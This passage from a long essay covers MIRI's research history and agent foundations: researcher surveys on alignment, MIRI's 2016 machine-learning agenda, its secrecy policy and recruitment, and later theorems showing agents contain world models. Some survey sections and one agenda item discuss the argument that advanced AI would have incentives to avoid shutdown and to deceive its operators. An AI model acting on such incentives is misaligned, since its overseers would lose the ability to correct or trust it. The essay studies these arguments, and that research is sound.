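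The two projects give some support to Ngo's view that language models helped to spread alignment ideas. In 2022, 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment. In Field's later survey, 67% of respondents knew at least a little about the alignment problem. But the samples and questions differ, and people interested in the subject may have been more willing to answer Field's survey. In 2023, prominent researchers also signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so language models may not be the only cause of the change.

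People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, but only 21% had a good knowledge of instrumental convergence, the term for this idea. At some point in the conversation, 55 of Gates's 97 interviewees accepted the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Thirty of these 55 had not heard of AI alignment. Alignment researchers therefore don't need to teach their vocabulary before explaining their arguments.

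Field concludes that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement. Among survey respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the difference does not show that reading changed their minds.

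Some of the correlations are also weak. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. A handful of safety researchers could have produced nearly all of this correlation. They made up 9% of respondents and rated their agreement at 1.57 out of 5 on average, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.42 between being a safety researcher and agreeing. If being a safety researcher also had a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the term, the two together would produce a correlation of −0.21 between knowing the term and agreeing, even if knowing it had no effect on anyone's opinion.

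Field also found that opinions formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected future systems to be agents with drives of their own. This fits Ngo's claim that the communities start from different basic concepts. Concern about catastrophic risks was not limited to one cluster, though, since 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. None of these answers is evidence that researchers use alignment ideas in their work.

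### What changes researchers' minds

Gates also asked interviewees whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive that had no built-in survival drive but noticed that shutdown would spoil its plans. At some point, 55 people accepted the argument that such systems would have this incentive and 51 rejected it, including at least 15 who did both. The most common objections were that designers would not choose such a loss function, and that people or other AI systems would provide oversight. Ngo would expect the objection about loss functions from researchers who think of a goal as something designers write down.

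Researchers in reinforcement learning already work with agents and rewards, so they should have found the arguments easier if the main obstacle were an unfamiliar ontology. They did find it easier to accept that systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. Of the 19 or so interviewees in reinforcement learning, 30% never accepted this argument, compared with 57% of a similar number in computer vision. For the argument about avoiding shutdown, which is closer to MIRI's work, the figures were 42% and 47%. The groups are small, but a shared vocabulary seems to have helped little with this second argument.

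Of the 55 interviewees who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them wanted to learn more first, or needed a more specific research question or some incentive. Their wish for specific questions supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on clearly posed problems. Some of those who were not interested said they would need to see examples of the risk in current systems, which fits Ngo's account better. Others had different research priorities.

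Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, and Gates thought the low response rate had biased the sample towards friendly people.

Gates and Collin Burns, who later worked on weak-to-strong generalization at OpenAI, also tested written introductions to AI safety. For the pilot study *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, they asked researchers who had published at three machine-learning conferences how much they liked each text, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Each text had 28 to 30 readers. They preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers in the 2016 review, got the highest ratings. Essays by Cotra and the philosopher Joe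 Carlsmith, which were popular among people already concerned about AI risk, got the lowest. In their comments, readers said they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk, and wanted empirical evidence.

This seems to support translation, but several commenters on the study disputed that interpretation. Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and discusses AI risk only in part of its last post. Readers may have preferred it because they had to accept less to agree with it. The authors' standing may also have mattered, and one commenter suggested repeating the test with the names swapped. Gates, who was not an AI researcher, agreed that perceived expertise was important but pointed out that Gates's own talk had done surprisingly well. The paper by Ngo and colleagues would have been a better test, since it presents the full argument to a machine-learning audience.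 Gates was especially interested in how it would do, but the pilot had concentrated on shorter texts.

The commenters also argued about whether to lead with uncontroversial points. One thought this would get researchers thinking about related topics, so that they might be more receptive to arguments about existential risk a year later, or even come up with those arguments themselves. Another feared that people would start choosing arguments for being convincing rather than true. The first replied that nobody should say anything untrue, and that researchers are freer to reject a conclusion when someone suggests a topic to them than when someone presses the conclusion on them.

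Field tested short readings more rigorously by assigning them at random. Each respondent read an excerpt by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but concern about AI rose only slightly after the readings, and Field found no significant effect from any of them. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest change. The respondents also could not question what they read, whereas Gates's interviewees could raise objections and hear answers.

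## MIRI's publishing, secrecy and recruitment

Even researchers convinced by these arguments would have found MIRI's research hard to follow and even harder to join. MIRI published little where machine-learning researchers look for new work. From 2018 it kept most of its results private, and it never found a reliable way to train newcomers.

### Publishing outside academic subfields

Machine-learning researchers mostly find one another's work through conferences, but much of MIRI's research belonged to no academic subfield and had no obvious conference where it could be presented. In 2016, Open Philanthropy criticised MIRI's isolation, as well as its manner, which it said put mainstream researchers off. MIRI had limited contact with universities, and apart from Jessica Taylor, then a recent hire, its staff had very little hands-on experience with machine learning. Open Philanthropy saw the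 isolation as a weakness in its own right because it suspected that safety research works best in close contact with the latest machine-learning research.

In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares explained why he avoided academic papers. MIRI's researchers valued a result mainly for making them less confused, and he knew of no AI venue where they could present a result on that basis. Once someone has cleared up a confusion, the answer usually sounds obvious, which makes it hard to present as impressive. Soares thought the papers he had written for academic publication poorly explained what had confused him and how the result had helped, and he apologised for this. Reviewers had complained about the same problem in 2016.

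MIRI did better when a community already cared about the problem. For example, Fallenstein and Kumar published their well-received HOL paper at a conference on interactive theorem proving.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI had funded, blamed MIRI for some of the isolation. In an online comment after MIRI had given up most of its technical research, Kosoy credited it with solid contributions but said that out of hubris it had engaged too little with existing work. Kosoy, whose own research applies learning theory to alignment, named learning theory, complexity theory and control theory as the main omissions. Kosoy added that the 2016 reviews had already pointed out a "not invented here" attitude, but that such an attitude reinforces itself. Kosoy had felt uncomfortable criticising MIRI while on its payroll, although MIRI had never discouraged it.

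Some of MIRI's later work was also closely related to existing work in mathematics. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) names Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames among its most interesting public research that year. Standard models start with an agent and an environment that exchange information through fixed channels. Cartesian frames treat that division as depending on how one chooses to describe the situation. Academics study the same structure under the name "Chu spaces", as a commenter pointed out in the discussion of *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, an essay from early 2022. The commenter thought that many academics working on such subjects still considered AI safety silly, but might change their minds if agent foundations researchers engaged with them seriously.

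### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

In 2016 MIRI tried to move closer to machine learning by announcing a second research agenda, on which it planned to spend about half of its research time. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch (2016) asked which design principles would keep learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as the systems became more intelligent and autonomous. A workshop talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2016), gave two assumptions behind the agenda: future AI systems might closely resemble those of the time, and AGI might arrive soon. The agent foundations agenda took no position on either.

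The new agenda consisted of eight problems.

| Problem | Question |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | How can a system notice that its training data do not settle a new case, and tell its operators? |
| Robust human imitation | How can a system learn to imitate people doing complex and difficult tasks? |
| Informed oversight | How can a system learn to act in ways that help an overseer judge its actions? |
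| Generalizable environmental goals | How can a system pursue a goal about the world instead of its own sensor readings? |
| Conservative concepts | How can a classifier learn concepts that leave out unusual and borderline cases? |
| Impact measures | What would give a system a reason to avoid side effects? |
| Mild optimization | How can a system stop once it has achieved its goal well enough? |
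| Averting instrumental incentives | How can designers remove a system's default incentives to deceive people or compete for resources? |

MIRI illustrated two of these with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that can identify ambiguity notices that its training has not settled whether cats are food, and asks someone. A robot with conservative concepts assumes cats are not food, because leaving out some foods is safer than including a pet. MIRI admitted it was unclear how to formalise this kind of reasoning.

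MIRI's new agenda overlapped with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Open Philanthropy's four advisers had written with others. Informed oversight, for instance, was close to what that paper called scalable oversight. But "Concrete Problems" started from the long-term problems that were easiest to study in existing systems, while agent foundations started from the ones that people understood least. MIRI placed its new agenda between the two. Open Philanthropy saw the change as one reason to expect MIRI's research to improve, although it thought MIRI might have less of an advantage in work that others could do.

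By 2017 the agenda had stalled. Taylor, who officially led it, explained why in a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS abbreviates the title of the 2016 paper). She had made some concrete attempts at ambiguity identification, but they now looked like a dead end. She and her colleagues had gained only a slightly better, still vague understanding of many of the other problems.

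Her main explanation was that the problems were very hard, and that MIRI had chosen them in the wrong way. Agent foundations researchers had worked on logical uncertainty because they felt strongly that it must have a solution. Even before logical induction, they could imagine a method that would get the probabilities right in the limit. The case for the machine-learning problems was weaker. Someone would notice a flaw in an existing method, such as using a reward signal to represent a goal about the world, and observe that people don't seem to have this flaw. That made a better method plausible, but the researchers had no idea how to start looking for one.

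There was also no clear way to recognise a solution. Taylor was not even sure that the problem of environmental goals could be stated mathematically. She preferred theory to experiments, and these problems turned out not to suit purely theoretical work. She kept finding other things that felt better to work on, including the logical induction paper and why Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed. She thought this was mostly the right choice, though it made the official account of her work somewhat misleading.

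Taylor's account suggests that MIRI lacked suitable people for the agenda as much as it lacked suitable problems. A group of machine-learning engineers could have built crude solutions and learned from how those solutions failed, as other researchers later did with goal misgeneralization. Taylor was the only person at MIRI with much experience of that kind, and she preferred theory. Some of the same problems became better known outside MIRI. For instance, many of the experts in Field's survey knew something about scalable oversight.

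Taylor originally counted it in the agenda's favour that outsiders could understand it, but she later gave this less weight. She argued that people who do not work on alignment are worse at telling good alignment research from bad, so researchers who need their approval will feel pressure to do worse work. She still thought being understandable did slightly more good than harm, but she planned to choose research by her own standards first and work out how to explain it afterwards. The 2016 reviews count partly against her argument, because outsiders could judge whether the proofs in her delays paper worked, even if they were less able to judge whether the paper mattered for alignment.

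### The nondisclosure policy

In 2017 MIRI began its next research programme, which again moved away from machine learning. Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein wanted new foundations for optimisation that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that produces trained networks. MIRI's staff tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, so good engineers could contribute. MIRI's earlier work had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. But Soares warned that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

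In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

One reason for MIRI's secrecy was the risk of helping people build dangerous AI. According to Soares, a theory of safe optimisation could resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. Interval arithmetic shows how large rounding errors might be, but it does not make calculations faster. MIRI would want to spread a theory like that as widely as possible. Or the theory could resemble probability theory, which cannot classify photographs by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Publishing a theory of that kind might speed up dangerous research, and Soares thought it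 very difficult to tell in advance what a new insight would lead to.

MIRI's researchers also said that this worry made them shy away from promising ideas. They reported thinking more freely and brainstorming for longer at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. MIRI offered only these reports as evidence, so it is hard to tell how much the policy improved the research.

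MIRI was also no longer trying to win over the wider field. Soares thought most research motivated by AGI safety already aimed partly at influencing others, so MIRI could add more by working directly on the problem. He believed ideas spread quickly among scientists once the underlying concepts become coherent, and that promoting them earlier does little good. For example, he said machine-learning scientists had begun to take AI risk seriously only after the idea's main proponents had cleared up their own confusions. Ngo's advice in 2026 was similar but did not depend on secrecy.

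Soares thought outsiders would lose little. Machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and he often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood the reasons for them. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, who discovered many facts about electricity and magnetism but could not put them into mathematics. Most scientists could ignore the notes and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense those facts into a few equations.

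The comparison also supports the opposite conclusion. Maxwell didn't work in Faraday's laboratory, and he could write the equations only because he could read Faraday's work. If someone outside MIRI could have done the same for its research, the policy would have kept the notes from that person. Readers who misunderstand why a paper was written may also need a better explanation rather than fewer papers.

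MIRI acknowledged that the policy had substantial drawbacks. MIRI would have more trouble attracting and evaluating new researchers, getting feedback from scientists elsewhere, persuading donors and sharing insights with other researchers as they arose. It would also face the social and practical difficulties of keeping secrets. Soares intended to work hard on recruitment and was not very worried about helping other researchers, but he expected to bear the remaining drawbacks in full. He accepted that the policy would hurt collaboration with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems, and suggested that they get in touch or consider joining MIRI.

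The policy change had some drawbacks that were easy to miss. A newsletter writer covering alignment research had made MIRI a standing offer to help summarise its new work. In the discussion of *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, the writer recalled that they stopped bothering to remind MIRI of the offer after the change.

### The failure of the private research

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a mistake in the underlying theory, but he thought the project was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research and others moved on to new experiments.

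Outsiders could not help work out what had gone wrong, because they had never seen the research. If MIRI had published it, they might have found the mistake or learned which approach to avoid. They learned from the announcement only that a capable group had spent about three years on an alternative to gradient descent and lost confidence in it.

Secrecy does not explain why so few people initially took up agent foundations. Dewey was already trying to explain the low uptake in 2017, before MIRI announced its secrecy policy. MIRI also continued to publish some theory, including "Embedded Agency" and Cartesian frames. But it warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research, so even someone who had read everything it published could not judge how the institute was doing.

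Donors kept funding MIRI at first. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from other sources, and it held no formal fundraiser that winter. The issue came up again in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, where one commenter asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs and their costs, and thought that withholding most of its work was a poor way to raise money from the public.

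A MIRI employee replied that no such list existed because MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because of secrecy. MIRI mainly sought donors who were comfortable with that. The employee considered the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency among people working on AI. The employee thought a later research push, in about 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Donors could compare the employee's opinion of the Agent Foundations team with published papers, but they would have to take the opinion of the later push on trust.

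### Recruitment and training

In 2018 MIRI was running several programmes that could help it find new researchers. It held four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. It also gave people grants to study machine learning for three months. That summer it took six interns and 30 summer fellows, and it recommended both programmes mainly to mathematicians interested in agent foundations. MIRI did not require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience, but recruits had to be in Berkeley to work on the projects it considered most exciting.

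Newcomers also needed time to get used to MIRI's way of thinking. Soares admitted that many people who eventually found its views convincing had at first thought them weird or wrong, and often took months to change their minds. He suggested that newcomers read Yudkowsky's writing, attend workshops or spend time with people in or near MIRI. Attending workshops and meeting people were easier for someone who lived nearby than for a researcher with a job in another city.

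*Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* reports that by early 2022 MIRI no longer seemed to be running its own internships or the workshops for computer scientists. According to the essay, someone who studies machine learning to work on safety can take a well-paid industry job if the plan fails, or work in industry first to gain experience. They also have good courses, scholarships and an established route through a master's degree and a doctorate. Someone who studies agent foundations, by contrast, learns things that few other employers want. The essay suggests that they would need savings to cover three to twelve months of study and research, with no qualification at the end.

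Newcomers to agent foundations also had no good way to prove their ability. Passing peer review gives a researcher some credibility, even among strangers. Votes on alignment forum posts partly reflect how popular or accessible a post is, and they count for little outside the field. Another commenter said they published mainly in academic style because the forum rewarded people for finding fault with one another's approaches instead of building on them.

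One commenter, who was working on ways to train such researchers, replied that the difficulties came from the research itself. According to the commenter, who gave no figures, MIRI's internships and workshops had produced few new theorists because the field was "preparadigmatic". Its researchers do not yet agree on how to frame the problems, which skills they need or how to judge the results, so nobody knows what a course should contain. Finding a new approach without guidance is also a central part of the work, and the commenter argued that the field would attract unsuitable people if newcomers could enter without doing this.

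The essay's author answered that the existing route also selected for people who had savings or lived near San Francisco, neither of which has anything to do with research talent. Philosophy teachers face a similar lack of agreement and deal with it by introducing students to a wide range of views.

Taylor, by contrast, had said in 2017 that agent foundations had clearer standards for recognising a good solution than the machine-learning agenda did. She and the commenter could both be right if researchers agree on whether a theorem solves a given problem but disagree about which problems matter. In that case, MIRI could have taught people to work on logical uncertainty or decision theory under supervision and let them decide later whether those were the right problems. Doctoral students in mathematics learn similarly. Open Philanthropy's advisers had also stressed the value of supervision.

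Another commenter had talked to people at MIRI about setting up an apprenticeship similar to a doctorate, and had found little interest. The commenter did not know why, but guessed that the reasons might include a dislike of academia, a belief that MIRI already had the best people, or a reluctance to spend time teaching. At a recent conference, the commenter had attended an AI safety session with about 12 tables for different topics. Almost every table was full, but only two people sat at the agent foundations table.

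### The 2024 strategy change

After the private research failed, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans and explaining its views to others working on AI risk. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it doubted that alignment research would succeed in time without such a halt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was nine years until AGI. Policymakers and the public had also responded to warnings about human extinction better than MIRI expected.

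This left little room for the Agent Foundations team. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or turning it into an independent group that would raise its own money under MIRI's legal sponsorship. They decided to part ways with it instead, and the team left at the end of June. A MIRI employee said the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although the employee thought it was good that the research existed.

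The decision surprised one critic. A pause in AI development is useful because it gives people more time, so the critic expected MIRI to keep sponsoring research on the problems they would need to solve. The employee replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research and expected to support more. Someone who helped the departing researchers look for a new home had also opposed the split at first, but came to think the researchers would be better off setting their own agendas than working for an organisation that had little hope for their work.

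Kosoy thought that MIRI had harmed the field's reputation by giving up on the agent foundations agenda. Because MIRI had created and promoted the agenda, many people concluded that any similar approach was bound to fail. MIRI's extreme pessimism also discouraged people, because anyone who shared it had little reason to try. Kosoy agreed that the situation was grim but considered MIRI overconfident. Kosoy argued that if people understand AI and agency as poorly as MIRI said, they should also be less certain about how soon advanced AI will arrive.

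## Agent theory in machine-learning papers

MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations research in 2024, but theorems about agents, mostly by people outside MIRI, have since appeared at leading machine-learning conferences. Altair thinks many people don't "get" agent foundations partly because it studies something in the real world by almost purely mathematical methods, and its researchers are still deciding which mathematical objects to use. The papers that reached machine-learning researchers usually specified the object on the first page, and it was a decision process or neural network that readers already knew.

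### The world-model theorem

One aim of agent foundations is to prove selection theorems, which are results about the internal structure of systems that have been selected for certain behaviour. As *seven ways to improve the internal model principle* explains, researchers would most like to know when selection produces "agent-like structure", which normally means a world model, a search process and some representation of values. Such a theorem would apply to trained networks, because training is a form of selection.

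Researchers in reinforcement learning had their own reasons to ask about world models. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. Many later agents learned to act directly from experience and did well on a wide range of tasks without an explicit model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove that any agent that becomes this general must learn a model implicitly. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *General agents need world models*.

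The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current state. The transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if its chance of success on every goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

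The proof is a procedure for recovering any transition probability by questioning the agent:

1. Pick a state, an action and a possible result, and call the probability of that result p.
2. Set the agent a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. Its first move commits it either to getting the result at most r times in N attempts, or to getting it more than r times.
3. Raise r from 0 to N and note where the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r".
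4. Divide that value of r by N to estimate p.

Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door 10 times (N = 10), and each push has a 70% chance of opening it (p = 0.7). The door opens more than six times with probability 65%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than 6" over "at most 6". It opens at most seven times with probability 62%, so the agent chooses "at most 7" over "more than 7". Someone who sees only that the agent switches at 7 can work out that p lies between about 0.65 and 0.74.

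An imperfect agent gives a blurrier answer. With a failure rate of 10%, the robot still has to switch at 7, because choosing wrongly at 6 or 7 would cost it too much. With a failure rate of 50%, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

$$|\hat P - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, so 100 attempts at the door require a depth of 201. With a 10% failure rate, the error is at most 0.048 for 100 attempts and 0.0048 for 10,000. Even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it meets the condition for deep enough goals.

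The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the door falls off its hinges once in a thousand pushes, the same agent at depth 201 could be wrong by 0.0033, more than three times the true probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn such unlikely transitions. This matters for safety because the most harmful outcomes may be rare. Many are also irreversible, and the theorem does not cover irreversible changes, because it assumes the agent can always return to any state.

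A second theorem shows why depth is necessary. An agent that cares only about the next state needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if they are perfect.

They also tested the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records made them better at deep goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error in the recovered model still shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the goal depth n increased, which is the rate one would expect from the theorem.

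### What the theorem says about an agent's mind

The result is about information in the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues note that it does not show that the agent uses a model to plan, and does not support deeper claims about what the agent knows. They also contrast it with the classic theorems of decision theory, which show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had beliefs and a utility function. One can assign such beliefs even to an agent that moves at random, but they may have nothing to do with its surroundings, whereas the new theorem recovers the true probabilities.

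The procedure uses unusual goals. To choose between "at most 6" and "more than 6", an agent has to compare the odds of the two outcomes, so setting such a goal is close to asking for the probability directly. An agent that is excellent at ordinary tasks might be hopeless at this one. Before applying the theorem to a language model, someone would have to show that the model does well on goals of this kind. The experiment did not involve language models.

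Other machine-learning researchers have already used the theorem as motivation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it when arguing that general agents need world models, and then trains language models to simulate the environments agents work in. The project used the theorem's conclusion but did not need the procedure for questioning an agent, because its researchers trained the world model themselves.

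### Extensions from both communities

The theorem addresses a question also studied in agent foundations, but it did not come from MIRI's mathematics. Richens and colleagues cite John Wentworth, who popularised the term "selection theorem", for his discussion of the good regulator theorem of 1970. That theorem is much weaker than the claim it supposedly proves, that anything able to control a system must be a model of it, because the "model" can be a rule that takes the same action in every state.

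Agent foundations researchers soon recognised the DeepMind work as relevant to their own. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to many changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. A participant in Altair's fellowship programme wrote *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, which treats that result as part of the selection theorems agenda. Santiago Cifuentes then extended the 2025 theorem at Dovetail, a group that describes its approach to AI safety as "foundational mathematics research", according to *agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*.

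Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, first allows the agent to choose at random. The procedure still works if the failure rate is below 50%, so an agent below that rate cannot avoid learning about the world by mixing its strategies. At 50%, the agent can toss a coin for every either-or goal and reveal nothing. Allowing randomness loosens the bound. For 100 attempts at the door and a 10% failure rate, the possible error rises from 0.048 to 0.074.

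He also finds simpler goals that work for deterministic agents. Each offers a choice between two unbroken runs, rather than covering every combination of successes and failures. Suppose the robot would rather commit to the door opening three times in a row than to its failing once, but prefers one failure to four openings in a row. Then p³ is at least 1 − p and p⁴ is at most 1 − p, which places p between 0.68 and 0.72. These two choices narrow the range further than the switch at 7 did. The method's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

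Cifuentes's last extension is the strangest, because it implies that an agent can know the layout of a world it cannot see. The theorem remains true if the agent sees only part of the state, and even if every state looks identical to it. Cifuentes explains that the best strategy for the proof's goals, after the first move, is to wander at random, since a random walk will make all the required attempts given unlimited time. The agent has to think only about its first choice, and for that it needs to know p.

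The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Much of the original result therefore depends on the choice of goals, and Cifuentes leaves open what can be recovered when goals refer only to what the agent observes.

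Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, addresses partial observation differently. His agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will produce a certain observation. For a bet with two complementary outcomes, he shows that

$$\text{regret}=w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m},$$

where regret is the proportion by which the agent falls short of the best chance of success, w is its probability of making the worse bet, and m is the distance of the true odds from 50%. If the better bet wins 80% of the time, an agent with a regret of 3% can choose the worse one only 4% of the time. If it wins 51% of the time, the same regret allows the agent to choose wrongly about three times in four. Good performance therefore forces an agent to distinguish only the cases that matter to its bets.

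This leads to a theorem about memory. For example, an agent might reach two identical-looking corridors by different routes, with a door that opens 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. An agent that has forgotten its route must bet the same way in both, so its average regret is at least 37.5%. To do better, it must remember something that distinguishes the two routes. Nayebi proves a general version and shows that, when the tests and some further conditions are the same, two successful agents with no unnecessary memory must store the same distinctions, though perhaps in different forms.

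Simple bets show only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely. To estimate the probability the agent assigns, Nayebi lets it choose between the bet and a lottery with known odds, and varies those odds. If the agent prefers the bet to a lottery with a 70% chance of winning but not to one with an 80% chance, it presumably thinks the bet has a 70% to 80% chance of winning.

| | Richens and colleagues | Cifuentes | Nayebi |
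|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's choices | deterministic | random choices allowed | random choices allowed |
| Required success | near the best on every goal considered | near the best on every goal considered | near the best on average |
| What the agent sees | everything | everything or only part | everything or only part |
| What its choices reveal | transition probabilities | transition probabilities, if goals refer to true states | transition probabilities if it sees everything; otherwise the odds of future observations |

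In a paper published at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Nayebi answers a question that Richens and colleagues had left open, and credits Wentworth with the style of argument. The paper uses bets much as logical induction does, but the resemblance is only in technique. Nayebi's agent bets on what it will observe, and Nayebi draws on older work about regret and the scoring of forecasts.

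He warns that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will distinguish cases that its goals never test. The paper also says that competence across changing conditions selects for lasting internal variables "resembling functional primitives of emotion". But the proof requires only a memory of which conditions currently apply, such as a thermostat's record of whether it is summer or winter.

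### Belief states in transformers

All these theorems are ways to infer an agent's knowledge from its choices. Other researchers look for that knowledge inside a network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked what structure a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would need to predict text well.

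They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between states that the observer cannot see and emits a token, or symbol, at each step. Because the researchers design the process, they can calculate what an ideal observer would believe about its current state. If η is the observer's present belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after token x the new belief is

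$$\eta'=\frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where T<sup>(x)</sup> contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of their examples is a process that repeats three steps, emitting 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins partway through does not know which step comes next.

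| Tokens seen | Belief that the next step is fixed 0 / fixed 1 / random | Chance that next token is 1 | Chance that the token after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0, then 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 0% |

All three observers make the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for the one after. A network trained only to predict the next token could make that forecast without distinguishing between their beliefs, but its forecast one step later would be worse. Shai and colleagues therefore predicted that transformers would represent all three beliefs distinctly.

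Each belief about three hidden states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with a corner for certainty about each state. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern with fine detail at every scale. The researchers trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded its residual stream, the list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and updates. They used linear regression to look for a two-dimensional projection of those numbers that matched the ideal beliefs. The fractal appeared in the projection and became clearer over the course of training. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong sequence, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

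The paper is best known for its fractal, but its other main test is better evidence for the theory. The fractal comes from Mess3, where an observer's belief and its forecast for the next token contain the same information, so a network that stored only forecasts would produce the same picture. The other test uses a process that emits two random bits and then a third computed from them. Many of this process's 36 belief states share a forecast, so the test can distinguish beliefs from forecasts. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but only weakly matched distances between forecasts (R² = 0.31). The close match with beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. This is consistent with the theory, because the last layer needs only the next forecast and can discard the rest.

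The mathematics comes from computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study prediction in chaotic systems, rather than from MIRI's work. Both address what an ideal predictor must keep track of, as does Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff's predictor considers every program, but Shai and colleagues chose processes with a few states, so they could draw the answer before training the network. Any researcher with a small computer could repeat the experiment. Their observer only watches, so the setting leaves out most of what makes embedded agency difficult.

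### Belief states in language models

Small networks trained on artificial data might not resemble language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore gave six openly available language models sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Each sequence was 20,000 tokens long and repeated up to three letters in varying order, such as "F Q V F Q". The researchers invented 30 of these processes for the study, so they were probably not in the language models' training data. The researchers did not train the language models further, so each one had to infer the process from the sequence it was given.

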